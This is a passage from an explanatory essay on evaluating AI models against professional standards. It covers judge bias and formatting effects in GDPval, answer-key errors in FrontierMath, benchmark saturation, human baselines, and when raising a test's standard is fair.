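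Readers should check who did the grading before they compare GDPval scores. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as its judge. This model and two others gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases, but three models can agree because they share the same preferences.

The professionals' verdicts also varied with the format of the deliverable. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text and 48% when it was a slide presentation. Attractive layout may have swayed the graders, as confident prose sways lay judges. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks came from different kinds of work, so layout may not explain the whole difference. A clear slide can also be part of what a client pays for, so rewarding it is not necessarily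 a mistake.

GDPval is also limited because its requests contain nearly everything the model needs to know, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants and which of many files matter. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the requests, GPT-5 did worse.

More recent tests restore some of that difficulty. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, introduced a test on which the best model scored 12%. One of its tasks, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, involves searching about 2,000 files for the facts of a company takeover. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees. A claim that a model works "at a professional level" is thus hard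 to interpret without the name of the test.

OpenAI has also moved to longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2, an internal test with projects in consulting, finance and design, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The gain is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show whether either model matches a consultant.

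No test of this size exists yet for real contributions to a field, but researchers' own accounts give a first indication. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6%. These are the authors' own judgments, and specialists would still have to decide whether the papers matter. Authors who used AI without mentioning it aren't counted.

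### Errors in the experts' own tests

Experts make mistakes when they write tests, and a wrong answer key penalizes the systems that get the question right. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with support from OpenAI, is a collection of original problems by mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch AI's June 12 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By the count on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

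If 30% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that solves every problem will score about 70%. People may not notice the errors while systems still fail most of the problems, because a question with a wrong answer in the key looks like a hard question. As systems improve, the errors make up a growing share of the apparent failures, so they matter more.

Rankings can survive such errors. Epoch found that the corrections raised scores but left the order of the models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was still a fair guide to which model was better at mathematics, but it understated how much mathematics they could do.

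The correction also makes progress harder to measure. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original version in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September. Some of that rise may come from the better answer key. Epoch has run some earlier models on the corrected version, which is the right way to separate the effect of the new key from improvement in the models.

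Problems like FrontierMath's are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test material that had leaked into training data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, often rejected correct solutions to the tasks that models most frequently failed.

An evaluator should start by rechecking the questions that the best systems get wrong. An expert who didn't write these questions should solve them without seeing the answer key. If several strong systems give the same "wrong" answer, the key is especially suspect. But checking only the failures will miss questions where a system and the key share a mistake, so the expert should also check a random sample of the rest.

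### Raising a standard fairly

Before they see the results, evaluators should decide when they will raise a standard. Akhtar and colleagues recommend writing the rules for revising or retiring a test when designing it. A hospital that tests systems for writing drug-safety reports might commit to using harder cases once the two best systems have scored within the margin of error of each other for two rounds. It should also write down what it will conclude if a system passes, for example that the system may draft reports for a pharmacist to check. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result can find a reason to call the test too easy.

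Each new test should include some of the old items. Suppose last year's system scored 80% on the old cases and this year's scores 60% on harder ones. This looks like a decline, so the hospital runs both systems on both sets:

| System | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 80% | 40% |
| This year's | 95% | 60% |

The new system is better on both. The hospital should keep the old cases unpublished, because a developer could otherwise train a system on them, and the comparison would then exaggerate progress.

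Evaluators should put human work through the new test with the same judges, time limit and source material. GDPval compares each model's work with one professional's. If the evaluator also entered a second professional's work as though it came from another model, the score it received would be a professional baseline for the models' scores. A model that scored 60% when the second professional scored 58% would be about as good as that professional.

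Old ratings of human texts won't do for this purpose, because judges' standards can shift between sessions, as they did in the counseling study.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest another way to keep a test going, which is to replace the professional's work with a strong model's once systems routinely beat the professional. The test would then have no upper limit, since there would always be a better model to beat. But a win would show only that a system had improved on its predecessor. To compare it with people, the evaluator would have to keep some human work in the test.

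The easier tests remain useful as entry checks. Before Patwardhan and colleagues improved their instructions to GPT-5, more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide presentations had serious formatting errors. Any office assistant could find such faults in a minute, so there is no reason to pay an engineer to grade the work for an hour first. Entry checks also show whether a new version of a system has lost an ability that the old one had. However, an evaluator who wants to judge the content should have the formatting repaired instead of rejecting the work.

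### Moving the goalposts

An obvious objection is that critics keep changing the test so that machines never pass. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes the complaint that as soon as a system passes the best available test of intelligence, people declare the test inadequate and invent a more elaborate one. A long-standing ideal in the field supports the objection. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) lists among the properties of a good test that it should not need revising when technology and knowledge change.

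The usual argument for raising the standard is that a test measures nothing once it no longer separates systems. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) observed that several tasks no longer distinguished machines from people, and predicted that the puzzles websites use to block automated programs would also stop doing so.

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, shows why a harder version can be worthwhile. In OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5%, so that version barely distinguishes them. On the third version, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with its own software, which changes two settings, so the gap may not come entirely from the models.

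The reply is too strong if taken literally. A test that every system passes can't rank them, but it still shows that they can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation may mean a task is solved, provided the test was valid. Evaluators should acknowledge this publicly before they move on. Raising the standard is reasonable if they record the pass and ask a new question, but unfair if they use the new question to deny that the old one has been answered.

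Sometimes the old test never supported the claim people attached to it. *The Participation Game* (2023) gives this as one reason to go beyond the Turing test, since a program might imitate a person in conversation without thinking. This objection is more convincing from people who raised it before any program passed, as philosophers did decades ago, than from a company that announces a test as proof of expertise and drops it when a rival's model wins.

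The objection is right when human work would also fail the new standard. Experts score about 70% on GPQA Diamond, so a model doesn't need to score 100% to answer such questions as well as an expert. No generated paper fully met Lee and colleagues' conditions for follow-up research, but nobody graded human papers against those conditions, and they might also have failed. The 12% result on GDPx would be far below professional performance if professionals scored 90% under the same eight-hour limit, but close to it if they scored 15%.

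A test can also become so hard that it no longer distinguishes between systems at the bottom of the scale. Under30CEO reports that nearly every model scored zero on GDPx's finance and legal tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call a test "stagnated" when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. Zeros may be a useful warning to a law firm, but they don't help it choose between two models, as partial credit or some easier tasks would.

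There can be good reasons to demand more of a system than of a person. A pharmacist who makes a mistake in one leaflet may affect a few hundred patients, while a system that writes leaflets for every hospital in a country could repeat the mistake in all of them. A regulator could reasonably require a lower error rate from the system. The regulator should then state that the requirement is stricter than the human level and publish the human error rate beside it, so that nobody assumes a system that fails is worse than a pharmacist.
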